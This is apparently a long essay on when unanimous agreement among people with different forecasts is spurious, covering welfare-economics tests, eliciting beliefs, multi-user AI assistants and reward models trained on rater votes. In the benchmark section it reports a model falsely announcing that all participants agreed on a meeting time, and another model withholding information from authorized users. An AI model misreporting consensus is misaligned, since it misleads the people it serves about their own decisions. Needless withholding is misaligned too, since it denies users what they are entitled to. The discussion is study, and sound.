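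The decision about the bridge depends on the weights, though, and the theorem doesn't set them. If the traditionalists' utilities get more than about 61% of the weight, the same observer refuses to build. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a different objection, that the shared odds rule can bind the observer to a preference every member would abandon after pooling what they know. This is related to Mongin's worry about private information.

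### A forecast that everyone could hold

Suppose Alice prefers apples, Bob prefers bananas, and they swap fruit. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare this with a trade between Ann and Bill, who each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. They agree that Ann gets both dollars if the price is above $100 and Bill gets both if it isn't. The two trades have the same mathematics, but Ann's and Bill's forecasts cannot both be right, whereas a taste for apples cannot be mistaken.

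Banning every agreement between people with different forecasts would go too far. Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and would bring in $10 million if it succeeds. She puts the chance of success at 90% but does not want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 30%. He offers the $1 million in return for half the profit, so he will either lose $1 million or gain $4.5 million. Agnes and Barry disagree even about whether success is more likely than failure, so their deal fails both the same rankings test and the shared odds test. But the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. Barry's expected return is positive if the chance of success is above about 18%, and Agnes's is positive if there is any chance of success.

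This deal passes the "no-betting" test. The test requires that everyone affected prefer the option by their own forecast, and that there be at least one forecast under which they would all prefer it, even if nobody holds that forecast. For instance, Agnes and Barry would both sign if they both put the chance of success at 50%. Ann and Bill's deal fails because Ann gains only if the chance of expensive oil is above one half, and Bill only if it is below.

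An observer can run the test without knowing anyone's actual forecast, using only the members' utilities and the fact that they all prefer the option. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that a suitable shared forecast exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected members, there is some state of the world in which the option gives a higher weighted total than the alternative. If Alice and Bob count equally, the cake bet gives a weighted total of 15 whether the cake is red or green, while the split gives 20 either way, so the bet fails. The bridge passes because, if it brings only convenience, both camps are better off with it than without it, so the total rises under any weighting.

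The same researchers explain what is wrong with agreements that fail the test. Suppose the outcomes are sums of money, and a bookmaker learns only the members' utilities and that they accepted the option. If the option fails, she can design a bet that some of them will accept even if they start out facing no risk, and she can charge a fee for it. If it passes, she can't learn enough from their acceptance to do this. Pure bets, in which people who face no risk agree to create some, always fail the test.

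The test assumes the view of forecasts held by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, that people can argue about them and change their minds but usually cannot settle the matter by measurement. If probabilities could be measured as length is, members who disagreed could check, and the test would be unnecessary. If probabilities were just a mathematical device for describing choices, a difference in forecasts would be no more suspicious than a difference in tastes.

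Mongin would still reject the test. Even if both camps forecast 5%, their values would clash, which is enough for him to call their agreement spurious. The no-betting test is for people who think only the conflicting forecasts are suspect.

A bet can also easily pass this test by accident. Suppose the cake bet adds that if the cake turns out to be blue, a second cake appears and each person gets a whole one. Neither Alice nor Bob thinks a blue cake is possible, so the addition changes nothing for them. But the bet now passes the test, because if both were certain the cake was blue, both would prefer the bet and get 30 each instead of 20.

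One could prevent this by accepting only shared forecasts that are weighted averages of the members' own forecasts. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler decline to do so because, if each member may be wrong, all of them may be wrong together. They also wanted the smallest departure from the ordinary Pareto principle, one that rejects an agreement only when no shared forecast could support it. That aim is reasonable for a regulator who hesitates to interfere with markets, but a system that carries out requests would have more reason to worry about cases like the blue cakes.

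### Judging by each member's forecast

Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a more demanding test. The agreement counts only if every affected member would gain from the option no matter which member's forecast was correct. To check this, the observer needs to know everyone's forecasts and utilities. An option that passes also passes the no-betting test, because any member's forecast can serve as the shared one.

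They explain the difference with two parents. If Ann and Bill are siblings, their mother may apply the no-betting test and ask them for one consistent story in which both gain from the trade. If they are strangers, Ann's father may ask her whether she is taking advantage of Bill. By her own forecast he is making a mistake, so she should warn him against the trade.

The tests give different results for another entrepreneur, Ada. She has to work 16 hours a day for three years to make her company succeed, and she puts the chance of success at 90%. Her investor, Babbage, puts it at 30%, which is enough for him to invest. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would want it if they agreed on 90%. But Babbage thinks a 30% chance does not justify Ada spending three years away from her children. So the deal fails Gayer and colleagues' test, because it is against Ada's interests on Babbage's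 forecast.

The bridge has the same structure. By the traditionalists' forecast both camps gain from it, but by the modernizers' forecast it is worth −7.6 to the traditionalists, so the agreement does not count. Even if everyone else in the country were a traditionalist, one modernizer who expected the bridge to end the old way of life, and welcomed that, would make the agreement fail the test. The test protects people from partners who expect them to lose, but it also gives one person with a baseless forecast as much influence as a well-informed majority.

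In 2014, the economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong published another test, which also has a version that adds up the members' utilities. They treat every mixture of the members' forecasts as reasonable. An option passes this "total welfare" version if its expected total utility is higher than the alternative's under every reasonable forecast, even if some members lose.

With the invented numbers, transformation is worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the two camps together, and convenience is worth 1 + 2 = 3. The bridge's expected total is 2.85 by the traditionalists' forecast and 0.6 by the modernizers'. Mixtures of the two forecasts give totals in between, so every total is above 0 and the bridge passes. But if the observer gives the traditionalists' utilities just 8% more weight, the total by the modernizers' forecast falls below 0 and the bridge fails. An observer who uses this test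 needs a defensible way to compare one camp's gains with the other's. The cake bet doesn't raise this problem, because it fails whatever weights the observer gives Alice and Bob.

### Members who give ranges

People often cannot assign a single probability to an event, so *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) lets each member hold a range of forecasts. A member clearly prefers one option to another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every forecast in that member's range. When everyone clearly prefers one option to another, the observer should prefer it too.

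They imagine the European Commission evaluating a climate policy. The French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. If the Commission gives both governments some weight and respects their clear agreements, it may use only forecasts that both find plausible, which means 40% to 50%. If the ranges did not overlap, it would have to ignore one government's interests. This rule gives a lot of power to a member who names a single figure. If the British insisted on exactly 45%, the Commission would have to use 45% or give Britain no weight.

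Letting each camp hold a range of forecasts can justify building the bridge. Suppose the traditionalists put the chance of transformation at 5% to 15% and the modernizers at 10% to 80%. Both camps still clearly prefer the bridge, since the traditionalists' whole range is below one in six. The ranges overlap between 10% and 15%, so the observer can give weight to both camps and build. Ranges cannot justify the cake bet in the same way, because no single forecast makes it good for both Alice and Bob. If both clearly preferred the bet, their ranges could not overlap.

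For members whose forecasts have nothing in common, Danan and colleagues offer a weaker "common tastes" test. The observer counts clear agreement only on options whose possible results everyone values in the same way, apart from the arbitrary scale. No member then has to be ignored, and the Commission may use any forecast between 10% and 60%. The bridge and the cake bet both fail this test because the members want opposite results.

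Overlapping ranges may not be enough if members find some forecasts in their range more plausible than others. Nakamura (2026) studies this case in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* A member can prefer an option that does slightly worse under an unlikely forecast, and the less plausible the forecast, the larger the shortfall the member tolerates. Nakamura proves that an observer who follows the Pareto principle must ignore somebody unless there is a forecast that all members consider most plausible. If Alice and Bob have the same range but she finds 30% most plausible and he finds 31%, the observer cannot give weight to both.

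Such a tiny difference can matter when the stakes are small. Any shortfall under a less plausible forecast is then small enough for a member to tolerate, so only the most plausible forecast counts. Alice chooses almost as if she were sure of 30% and Bob almost as if he were sure of 31%, so the earlier problem returns. The theorem assumes that each member cares about some result that the others are indifferent to, and that utilities have no upper or lower limit.

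Agreement can mislead even when the members hold the same range of probabilities. In Kurata and Nakamura (2025), *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. There are two possible states of the world. The reform gives Ann 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, and gives Bob −70 in the first and 30 in the second. Both think the chance of the first state is somewhere between 20% and 80%.

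With a forecast of 80%, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, so she will not say that the status quo is at least as good. With a forecast of 20%, Bob also expects to gain 10, so he will not say it either. This shared refusal should not stop an observer from ranking the status quo at least as high as the reform, because Ann and Bob together lose 40 from the reform in either state. Their unanimity is spurious even though their sets of forecasts are identical, because Ann relies on one end of the range and Bob on the other. An assistant could easily be misled by such a refusal if it asked both whether they were content with the current plan and treated two hesitant answers as support for changing it.

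Kurata and Nakamura prove that respecting every shared refusal of this kind is nearly impossible. An observer who does so must either give weight only to members who all hold the same single forecast or adopt one person's values. The difficulty disappears if he respects such refusals only where members value the results alike. His own range of forecasts must then be wide enough that, however one forecast is picked from each member's range, it includes some weighted average of those picked.

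In their companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), everyone knows the probabilities, but members are unsure how much they value the results. There the observer can respect shared refusals without adopting one person's values, provided that all members are sure that some result is better than some other. For every combination of utilities that the members consider possible, the observer's own set of possible utilities must include a weighted sum of them. So the dictator appears when members hesitate over forecasts and also want opposite things, not whenever they hesitate.

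### The bridge and the cake under each test

The table uses the single forecasts from the earlier examples. It compares the bridge with no bridge, and the cake bet with an even split. "Counts" means the members' agreement binds the observer, and "does not count" means he is free to decide on other grounds.

| Test | What the system must know | Cake bet | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rankings | How members rank events and results | Does not count | Does not count |
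| Shared odds | Members' forecasts | Does not count | Does not count |
| No betting | Members' utilities | Does not count: no shared forecast suits both | Counts: any shared forecast below one in six suits both camps |
| Each member's forecast | Forecasts and utilities | Does not count: by Alice's forecast, Bob gets 3 instead of 20 | Does not count: by the modernizers' forecast, it is worth −7.6 to the traditionalists |
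| Total welfare | Forecasts and utilities on a common scale | Does not count: the total is 30 instead of 40 | Counts with these numbers, but not if the traditionalists weigh 8% more |
| Common tastes | Forecasts or ranges, and utilities | Does not count | Does not count |

An AI system that uses any of these tests can split the cake, but the choice of test may decide whether it builds the bridge. If the system builds only when the agreement counts, it builds under the no-betting test but not under the test by Gayer and colleagues. The tests differ on whether the modernizers' forecast should be used to judge the traditionalists' interests. The traditionalists would say no, since they have heard that forecast, or could hear it, and think it is wrong. Someone worried about the modernizers' conduct would say yes, since the modernizers support a plan that they expect to ruin their neighbors' way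 of life.

The no-betting verdict also assumes that the modernizers value a bridge that brings only convenience at 1. If they valued it at −1, they would want the bridge only when the chance of transformation was above one in eleven. The traditionalists' limit is one in six, so both groups would want the bridge at any chance between the two, and the agreement would still count. At −2 or lower, no chance would make both groups want it, and the bridge would become a bet like the cake. The modernizers put the chance at 80%, so they would ask for the bridge in the same words in each of these cases.

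The rule for handling agreements that don't count matters as much as the test. The bridge agreement fails the shared odds test, but a system using the averaging rule that comes with that test would still build the bridge at equal weights. A system that refused every request that failed the test would not build it.

### Several requests at once

Systems that block requests also face a consistency problem. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator who screens trades and wants to meet three conditions. She should never object to a trade between people with the same forecast. She should accept several unrelated trades together if the people within each trade share a forecast. And if she accepts two unrelated trades together, she should accept each one alone. Only a policy of allowing every trade meets all three conditions.

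Two colleagues who expect rain might ask an AI office assistant to order umbrellas for a stall at the company fair, while two others who expect sunshine ask it to order ice cream for theirs. Each pair agrees about the weather and about what it wants, so each order passes the no-betting test on its own. If all four ask for both orders in one message, the request fails. The umbrella pair can expect to gain only if rain is more likely than not, and the ice cream pair only if it is less likely, so no single forecast gives all four an expected gain. The combined request also fails the test by Gayer and colleagues, because the ice cream pair thinks the umbrella pair will lose money.

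Nobody in this example is betting against anybody else. The assistant could avoid the mistake by splitting the message into two orders, since neither pair has a stake in the other's stall. It would then need a rule for when requests are separate, and that rule would also have to work for the two founders selling their firm, whose interests in the sale nobody can separate.

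## What an assistant can find out about the members' forecasts

Suppose the two founders tell their assistant to sell the firm. Every test of their agreement except the no-betting test requires the assistant to know what each founder expects the buyer to do. The no-betting test requires the founders' utilities instead, and the instruction contains neither. To estimate the forecasts, the assistant can study the founders' choices, ask them for probabilities or read what they have written, but each method can produce a wrong figure.

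### What a request reveals

In the two-person pattern from Mongin, a person prefers option *a* to option *b* when [P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)] is positive. Changing the sign of both brackets leaves the product unchanged. Suppose Alice gives E a 70% chance and values c at 1 and c′ at 0, while Bob gives E a 30% chance and values c at 0 and c′ at 1. Alice expects 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 from *a*, and Bob expects 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Both expect 0.3 from *b*, so they prefer *a* by the same margin.

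An example in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) adds a safe alternative. Two people consider a plan that will bring one of two results. Each values a different result at 1 and the other at 0, and each is 90% sure of getting the one they value, so both expect 0.9 from the plan. The safe alternative is worth 0.9 to one of them and 0.8 to the other. If both thought the two results equally likely, the plan would be worth 0.5 to each, and both would take the safe alternative. Brandl points out that no shared forecast would make both prefer the plan. An assistant that asked them to score the plan would get 0.9 from each and have no sign of a problem.

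An assistant that already knows the members' utilities can learn something about their forecasts from a request. If the traditionalists ask for the bridge, they must put the chance of transformation below one in six, so the assistant learns an upper limit on their forecast but not the exact figure. It learns nothing about the modernizers' forecast from the same request, because they would want the bridge whatever they expected.

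### Learning forecasts from choices

Choices between bets on the same prize reveal much more. The assistant could offer a traditionalist either $100 if the bridge transforms the country or $100 if a spinner lands on red. The prize is the same, so she should take the bet she thinks is more likely to pay. If red has a 50% chance and she picks the spinner, she thinks the chance of transformation is below 50%. The assistant then offers a spinner with a 25% chance of red, and each further choice halves the range her forecast could fall in. After ten choices, the assistant knows her forecast to within a tenth of a percentage point.

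Savage proved a general version of this. His conditions require, for example, that someone who would rather win $10 if there is a flood than if there is a drought would also rather win $1,000 if there is a flood. If a person's choices among all possible options meet the conditions, they fit only one forecast and, apart from the choice of scale, only one set of utilities.

Brandl's rule for combining a group's preferences depends on this result. It derives a forecast and a set of utilities from each member's preferences over every option. It then averages the forecasts, rescales each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds them up. But an office assistant sees only a few of its users' choices, and hardly any are between bets on the same prize.

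The spinner method also fails if the value of the prize depends on the event. Suppose the traditionalist puts transformation at 5%, but $100 would be worth five times as much to her in a transformed country, where she would have to buy what her family now makes. If $100 in an untransformed country is worth 1 to her, the bet on transformation is worth 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. A spinner can pay out in either kind of country, so a bet on red with chance x is worth x × (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1) = 1.2x. The two bets are equal when x is about 21%, which the assistant would record as her forecast. By that forecast the bridge would be worth about −0.5 to her, so the assistant would wrongly conclude that she was asking for something she expected to harm her.

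Observing more choices of the same kind would not correct the error. A choice depends on a state's probability multiplied by the value of the results in that state, and different pairs of numbers can give the same product. The traditionalist gives transformation odds of 5 to 95, but she would make the same choices if she gave it odds of 25 to 95 and valued money equally whether or not the country was transformed.

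Mongin sets this complication aside. According to the philosopher Jean Baccelli, any complete solution has to draw on preferences that go beyond choices. For example, the assistant could ask the traditionalist how much money in an unchanged country would be as good as $100 in a transformed one. Nobody can offer her a choice of futures, but she can answer the question. If she says $500, and five times as much money is worth five times as much to her, the assistant can divide the odds by five and recover her forecast of 5%. An economist with only a record of her purchases could not do this.

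Economists have also suggested learning a forecast indirectly, through a proxy. Suppose officials will count the trucks on the bridge in its first month. The traditionalist gives heavy traffic a 90% chance if transformation is coming, a 20% chance if it isn't, and a 23.5% chance overall. If p is her forecast of transformation, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.235, so p is 5%. The assistant can learn the 90% from a bet on traffic that is canceled unless the country transforms, and the 20% from one that is canceled if it does. In each of these bets, money has the same value to her whether she wins or loses. The assistant can learn the 23.5% from an ordinary bet on traffic, which pays out within a month, before the change that would alter what money is worth to her. The method requires a proxy that she will think about carefully, and three accurate answers instead of one.

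### Asking for a probability

Asking the members what chance they give to each result is simpler, but they may understand a result differently. In the interview with Filan, Critch imagined two people arguing about whether people should have privacy from AI systems. They narrow their dispute to whether people without such privacy will end up distressed, which one expects and the other doesn't. But one of them may count feeling slightly sweaty, with racing thoughts, as distress, while the other does not. They could expect the same thing to happen and still give opposite answers.

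The bridge forecasts of 80% and 5% could differ for the same reason. A modernizer might call the country transformed once foreign shops line the main street, while a traditionalist might use the word only if the crafts died out. The assistant should therefore ask about something anyone could count, such as the chance that fewer than half of today's farms will still be working in 25 years. It would also have to ask about utilities again, because the modernizers' 10 and the traditionalists' −10 were based on their own ideas of transformation.

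People may also answer carelessly or exaggerate. A scoring rule pays them according to how close their stated probability came to what happened. Bahel and Sprumont (2017), in *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, describe Savage's 1971 rules as the best-known way to reward honest answers.

In one common version, a person who reports a probability of r receives $100 × [1 − (x − r)²], where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the expected payment for a modernizer who really believes the probability of transformation is 80%.

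| Reported chance | Payment if transformation happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100.00 | $0.00 | $80.00 |
| 80% | $96.00 | $36.00 | $84.00 |
| 50% | $75.00 | $75.00 | $75.00 |
| 15% | $27.75 | $97.75 | $41.75 |

Under this rule, a person always earns the most on average by reporting their real forecast. If that forecast is p and they report r, the expected shortfall from $100 is 100 × [p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²], which equals 100 × [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]. Only the squared difference depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. Some other rewards for accuracy encourage exaggeration. A rule that paid $100 times the probability reported for the actual outcome would give the modernizer 80r + 20(1 − r) dollars on average, so he would do best to claim 100%.

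Scoring rules suit questions that are resolved quickly, such as next month's sales, but the question about the bridge would take a generation to resolve. The rules also depend on money being worth the same whatever happens. The traditionalist's money would be worth five times as much after transformation, so the traditionalist would do best to report 21%, the same wrong figure as before.

### Reading what members write

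If the members have already explained themselves in messages, the assistant may not need to ask. "Their companies have never bothered with us" is about what is likely to happen, and "I'd hate to see the weavers go" is about what the writer values. Many sentences combine the two. Someone who writes that the bridge is nothing to worry about may think that transformation is unlikely or that it wouldn't matter much. Choices have the same ambiguity, as the formula shows, and a rating without a comment gives the assistant even less information.

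The assistant often needs only a rough idea of a member's forecast. Under the test by Gayer and colleagues, the bridge agreement fails if any camp puts the probability of transformation above one in six. A modernizer who writes that the old ways will surely be gone within thirty years is above that limit whether he means 70% or 95%. If a member's statement could plausibly mean a probability above or below one in six, the assistant can ask him which he means.

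But people write messages to persuade, reassure or please someone, not to report their probabilities. A traditionalist trying to win over her neighbors may sound more certain than she is. Once members know that the assistant looks for forecasts in their messages, they have another reason to choose their words carefully.

### The reward for misstating a forecast

Gayer and colleagues' test works only if the modernizers report what they really expect. If they report 15% instead of 80%, the bridge appears to be worth 0.15 × (−10) + 0.85 × 2 = 0.2 to the traditionalists, and the agreement passes the test. By their real forecast, the modernizers gain 8.2 from the bridge. Under the scoring rule in the table, the lie costs them about $42, so the rule keeps them honest only if they value that sum more than the bridge. The test therefore depends most on the forecasts of the people with the strongest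 motive to hide them.

The no-betting test doesn't use members' forecasts, but it gives them a reason to misstate their utilities. If the modernizers valued mere convenience at −2, the bridge would count as a bet and fail the test. They could get it approved by claiming to value mere convenience at 1.

Members have no reason to lie if the assistant only counts requests. If it builds the bridge when both camps ask for it and not otherwise, neither camp can gain by asking for something it doesn't want. Bahel and Sprumont observe that majority voting between two fixed plans also gives members no reason to lie. Members have an incentive to mislead the assistant when its decision depends on the reasons for a request, or when it has several possible results to choose from.

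*Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (Bahel and Sprumont, 2020) studies rules by which a group chooses among plans whose results can depend on how an uncertain event turns out. The paper considers rules that are strategy-proof, meaning that no member ever has an incentive to misstate a forecast or a utility, and that pick any plan everyone ranks first. When there are at least three possible results and every plan is available, a rule that meets both conditions must give some member his or her favorite result in each state of the world. It can select that member in only three ways, though it may use different ways for different groups of states.

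- It can fix the division in advance, for instance by giving Bob his favorite result if the cake is red and Alice hers if it is green.
- It can let one member pick from a fixed menu of events the one she thinks most likely. She gets her favorite result if that event happens, and one other member, fixed in advance, gets his favorite if it doesn't.
- It can start from a fixed division between two members and swap their events if each thinks the other's event more likely.

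Swapping leads to the cake bet, which every test in the earlier table excludes. Suppose Alice starts with the right to the cake if it is green, and Bob with the right to it if it is red. She thinks red is more likely and he thinks green is more likely, so they swap. Alice now gets the whole cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green. An even split is neither person's favorite, so no strategy-proof rule of this kind can choose it.

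In the 2017 version of their work, Bahel and Sprumont describe two people with opposite favorites who each value a third result at 0.99 of their favorite. A strategy-proof rule cannot choose that third result in any state. Unless one member decides everything, such a rule will sometimes pick one plan when all the members prefer another.

An example with three people shows why the rules have to be so rigid. Suppose a family's assistant lets Mia name the likeliest weather for Saturday and choose the outing if that weather comes. If she names sun, Ben chooses if it is windy and Carla if it rains. If she names rain, Ben chooses if it is sunny and Carla if it is windy. Mia puts sun at 52%, wind at 12% and rain at 36%. She likes Ben's choice as much as her own and hates Carla's. If she honestly names sun, she has a 52% + 12% = 64% chance of an outing she likes. If she falsely names rain, the chance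 rises to 36% + 52% = 88%. Bahel and Sprumont use these probabilities to show that letting one person pick an event is safe from false reports only if the remaining events go to a single other person.

The theorem covers rules that must work for members with any forecasts and any utilities. An assistant that already knows that Alice and Bob both value half a cake at 20 can simply split it, because they have nothing left to misreport. Bahel and Sprumont leave open most cases where the members' preferences are limited. They show that the rules become less flexible when the available results differ across states, since members can then trade only states that offer the same results. An assistant that knows little about its users must choose between rules that give them some reason to lie and rules that can never compromise.

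### When forecasts agree and still mislead

Honest and precise forecasts can mislead an assistant even when they agree. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. He doesn't give the proportion, so suppose one ball in ten is white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer sees neither ball. All three know the proportion. They consider the event that the total number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two).

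If Alice drew a white ball, the total is even only if Bob also drew white, so she puts the chance at 10%. If she drew a black ball, the total is even only if Bob also drew black, so she puts it at 90%. Bob reasons the same way.

| What they drew | Their forecasts | Average | Is the total even? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both white | 10% and 10% | 10% | Yes |
| One white, one black | 10% and 90% | 50% | No |
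| Both black | 90% and 90% | 90% | Yes |

When both say 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the event they think unlikely has certainly happened. Brandl's rule would average their forecasts and give the event 10%. The observer can work out the right answer from the two forecasts in every row, while the average never gives that answer more than 90%.

Mongin's example requires that the members have different private information, that the observer learn their forecasts but not that information, and that the members not learn each other's forecasts. If Alice heard that Bob had also said 10%, she would realize that he had drawn a white ball and change her forecast to 100%. Bob would do the same if he heard hers. Mongin conjectures that for any number of rounds of such exchanges, one could design an example in which the members' agreement still misleads the observer afterward.

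An assistant that hears the members in separate chats is in the observer's position, even if it isn't free to disclose what it learns. It could combine two forecasts when neither member can. Some economists think an observer should take only utilities from the members and use his own forecast. Mongin replies that the observer would then be ignoring evidence, since in the urn example he can learn the truth from the members' forecasts alone.

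Economists call it "complementary ignorance" when people agree only because each lacks what the other knows. Suppose an office printer has stopped. The rollers and the power supply each have a 49% chance of being at fault, and the circuit board has a 2% chance. The assistant can order either a kit containing new rollers and a new power supply, or a new board. Alice finds that the power supply works, so she now puts the rollers at 96% and the board at 4%. Bob finds that the rollers work, so he puts the power supply at 96% and the board at 4%. Each privately asks the assistant to order the kit.

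Alice and Bob want the same thing, and both give the kit a 96% chance of fixing the printer. Their agreement passes every test in the earlier table. But if the rollers and the power supply both work, the board must be broken, and the kit won't fix the printer.

Pooling, or combining several forecasts into one, can help or hurt here, depending on the method. Averaging the forecasts gives the board a probability of only 4%, while multiplying them gives the right answer. The rollers get 0.96 × 0 = 0, the power supply gets 0 × 0.96 = 0, and the board gets 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Rescaling these figures to add up to 1 gives the board a probability of 1. Multiplication also works for the urn if the assistant knows the probability each person gives to every combination of draws.

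The assistant goes badly wrong if it knows only the members' summary forecasts. If Alice and Bob report only that the kit has a 96% chance of working, multiplying gives 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216 for the kit and 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 against it, which makes the assistant 99.8% sure of the wrong order. It has to ask them what they think is broken, as well as whether the kit will work.

Multiplying can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose both founders started with a 50% forecast that the buyer would keep the firm open, and each now puts it at 80%. If they learned separate things, multiplying correctly gives 0.64 for and 0.04 against, which rescales to about 94%. If they both read the same article, the right figure is still 80%. Starting forecasts matter too, since each current forecast already includes one. When two people began with the same forecast and then gathered separate evidence, the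 assistant should multiply their current forecasts for each possibility, divide by the starting forecast for that possibility, and rescale. So it needs to know where each forecast came from, which it can't learn from the number alone.

### How language models handle several users

To collect forecasts, an assistant would have to question several people, remember who expected what, and use what it learned without breaking confidences. Yang and colleagues tested related skills with three tasks. In the test of instructions from users of different rank, they scored both which instructions the model chose and how well it carried them out. In another, the model had to guard confidential information such as salaries, answering authorized users and refusing others, some of whom falsely claimed permission. In the third, it had to schedule a meeting by asking participants when they were free.

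The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the 26 models.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Helping authorized users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
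| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 47.6 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the highest average of the 26 models, at 90.5. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever revealed a secret but also withheld a lot of information from people entitled to it. Models tended to protect privacy less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. This decline matters for an assistant that hears one member's forecast in private and then spends weeks talking to the others.

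Scheduling is the closest of the three tasks to collecting forecasts, because the model has to identify missing information and ask the right person for it. It was also the hardest. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2% of the time when participants disclosed everything and 75.0% when they disclosed only part. The success rate was lower for larger groups. In one conversation, Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed on a time even though a participant had told it about a conflict.

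The chat interfaces in the test had no separate role for each person, so Yang and colleagues put everyone's messages into a single user turn, labeled by name. The scenarios and people were invented, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in the privacy and scheduling tasks. Human raters gave a sample of 60 cases an average plausibility score of 4.18 out of 5, but Yang and colleagues warn that scheduling scores depend on which model plays the users.

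Forecasts would be harder to collect than people's availability. A participant is either free on Tuesday or not, and the model could check a proposed time against what everyone had told it. None of the three tasks required a model to separate what people expected from what they wanted, or gave anyone a reason to lie about their calendar.

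## Unanimous ratings in human feedback

An assistant that talks to the people it serves can ask them what they expect to happen, but a reward model usually has only their ratings, so it cannot distinguish spurious agreement from genuine agreement.

### From votes to scores

Developers typically collect the ratings as comparisons and fit the reward model to the pooled judgments, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard practice. For each comparison, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. The developers then look for scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks answer *a* over answer *b* with probability

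1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is an answer's score. Only the gap between the two scores matters. If the votes split evenly, the best-fitting gap is 0. If nine raters in ten pick *a*, it is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If all of them pick *a*, a wider gap always fits better, so the votes push the scores apart until something else in the training stops them.

A reward model scores answers from features of their text, so it can score answers that nobody has rated. The chatbot can therefore pick up a general habit from votes on a few examples.

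### Two raters and a blunt answer

Suppose a user asks about a controversial tax, and two raters compare a blunt answer that takes a side with a hedged one that doesn't. Alice wants readers to adopt the blunt answer's position and is 80% sure that bluntness persuades people. Bob wants readers to reject that position and is 80% sure that bluntness repels them. The hedged answer doesn't change readers' views, so it is worth 0 to both raters.

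| | Worth of persuading readers | Worth of repelling them | Forecast chance of persuasion | Expected utility of the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | −1 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Bob | −1 | 1 | 20% | 0.6 |

Alice expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and Bob expects 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Both vote for the blunt answer, so the reward model receives two votes for it and none against.

If Alice and Bob both assigned probability p to persuasion, the blunt answer would be worth 2p − 1 to Alice and 1 − 2p to Bob, so at most one of them could prefer it. Their agreement therefore fails the no-betting test for the same reason the cake bet does. The values they expect from the answer add up to 1.2, but the values they actually get will add up to 0 whatever readers do.

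If Alice and Bob shared any forecast other than 50%, their votes would split, and the reward model would learn a gap of 0. Because they disagree about readers as well as about politics, they vote the same way, which gives the reward model the strongest evidence two votes can provide. Two raters who prefer a correct sum to an incorrect one would produce the same data.

The problem can arise even when raters don't all agree, and large groups rarely do. Suppose 50 raters share Alice's aim, 50 share Bob's, and nine in ten on each side expect readers to react as they hope. The blunt answer wins 90 of 100 votes, a log-odds gap of 2.2. If all 100 raters had the same forecast, it would win 50.

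Critch's agent keeps each principal's forecast and adjusts the principals' weights as evidence arrives, but a reward model keeps no forecasts. If blunt answers turn out to persuade readers, Bob has helped train a chatbot that does what he wanted to prevent, and it will keep doing so in every conversation. Even if he changes his mind after the first few, his rating stays in the training data.

Developers could tell raters to judge the quality of an answer, not pursue their political aims, and clear instructions would probably help. But Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an answer's helpfulness often depends on what happens after someone acts on it. A conscientious rater still has to forecast which answer will help the user more, and two such raters can have different ideas of what would help.

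### Evidence that ratings contain forecasts

Raters' forecasts of what the AI system will do can affect their ratings. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied these forecasts in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They imagine a rater comparing two clips of a self-driving car, one in which it takes a short road along a cliff and one in which it takes a longer road far from the edge. The short road is better if the car will drive perfectly after training, and the long road is better if it will sometimes swerve. Two raters who both want the car to arrive safely can therefore vote differently if their forecasts differ.

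In earlier models of rating, people either add up the rewards visible in a clip or judge each action as though the agent would behave perfectly afterward. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that a rater judges each action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as the rater expects. They tested the consequences of this assumption on a 49-square grid, with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent sometimes acted at random, and simulated raters compared routes based on how often they assumed it did so.

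| Random actions the raters assumed | Agent never acts at random | 10% of the time | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
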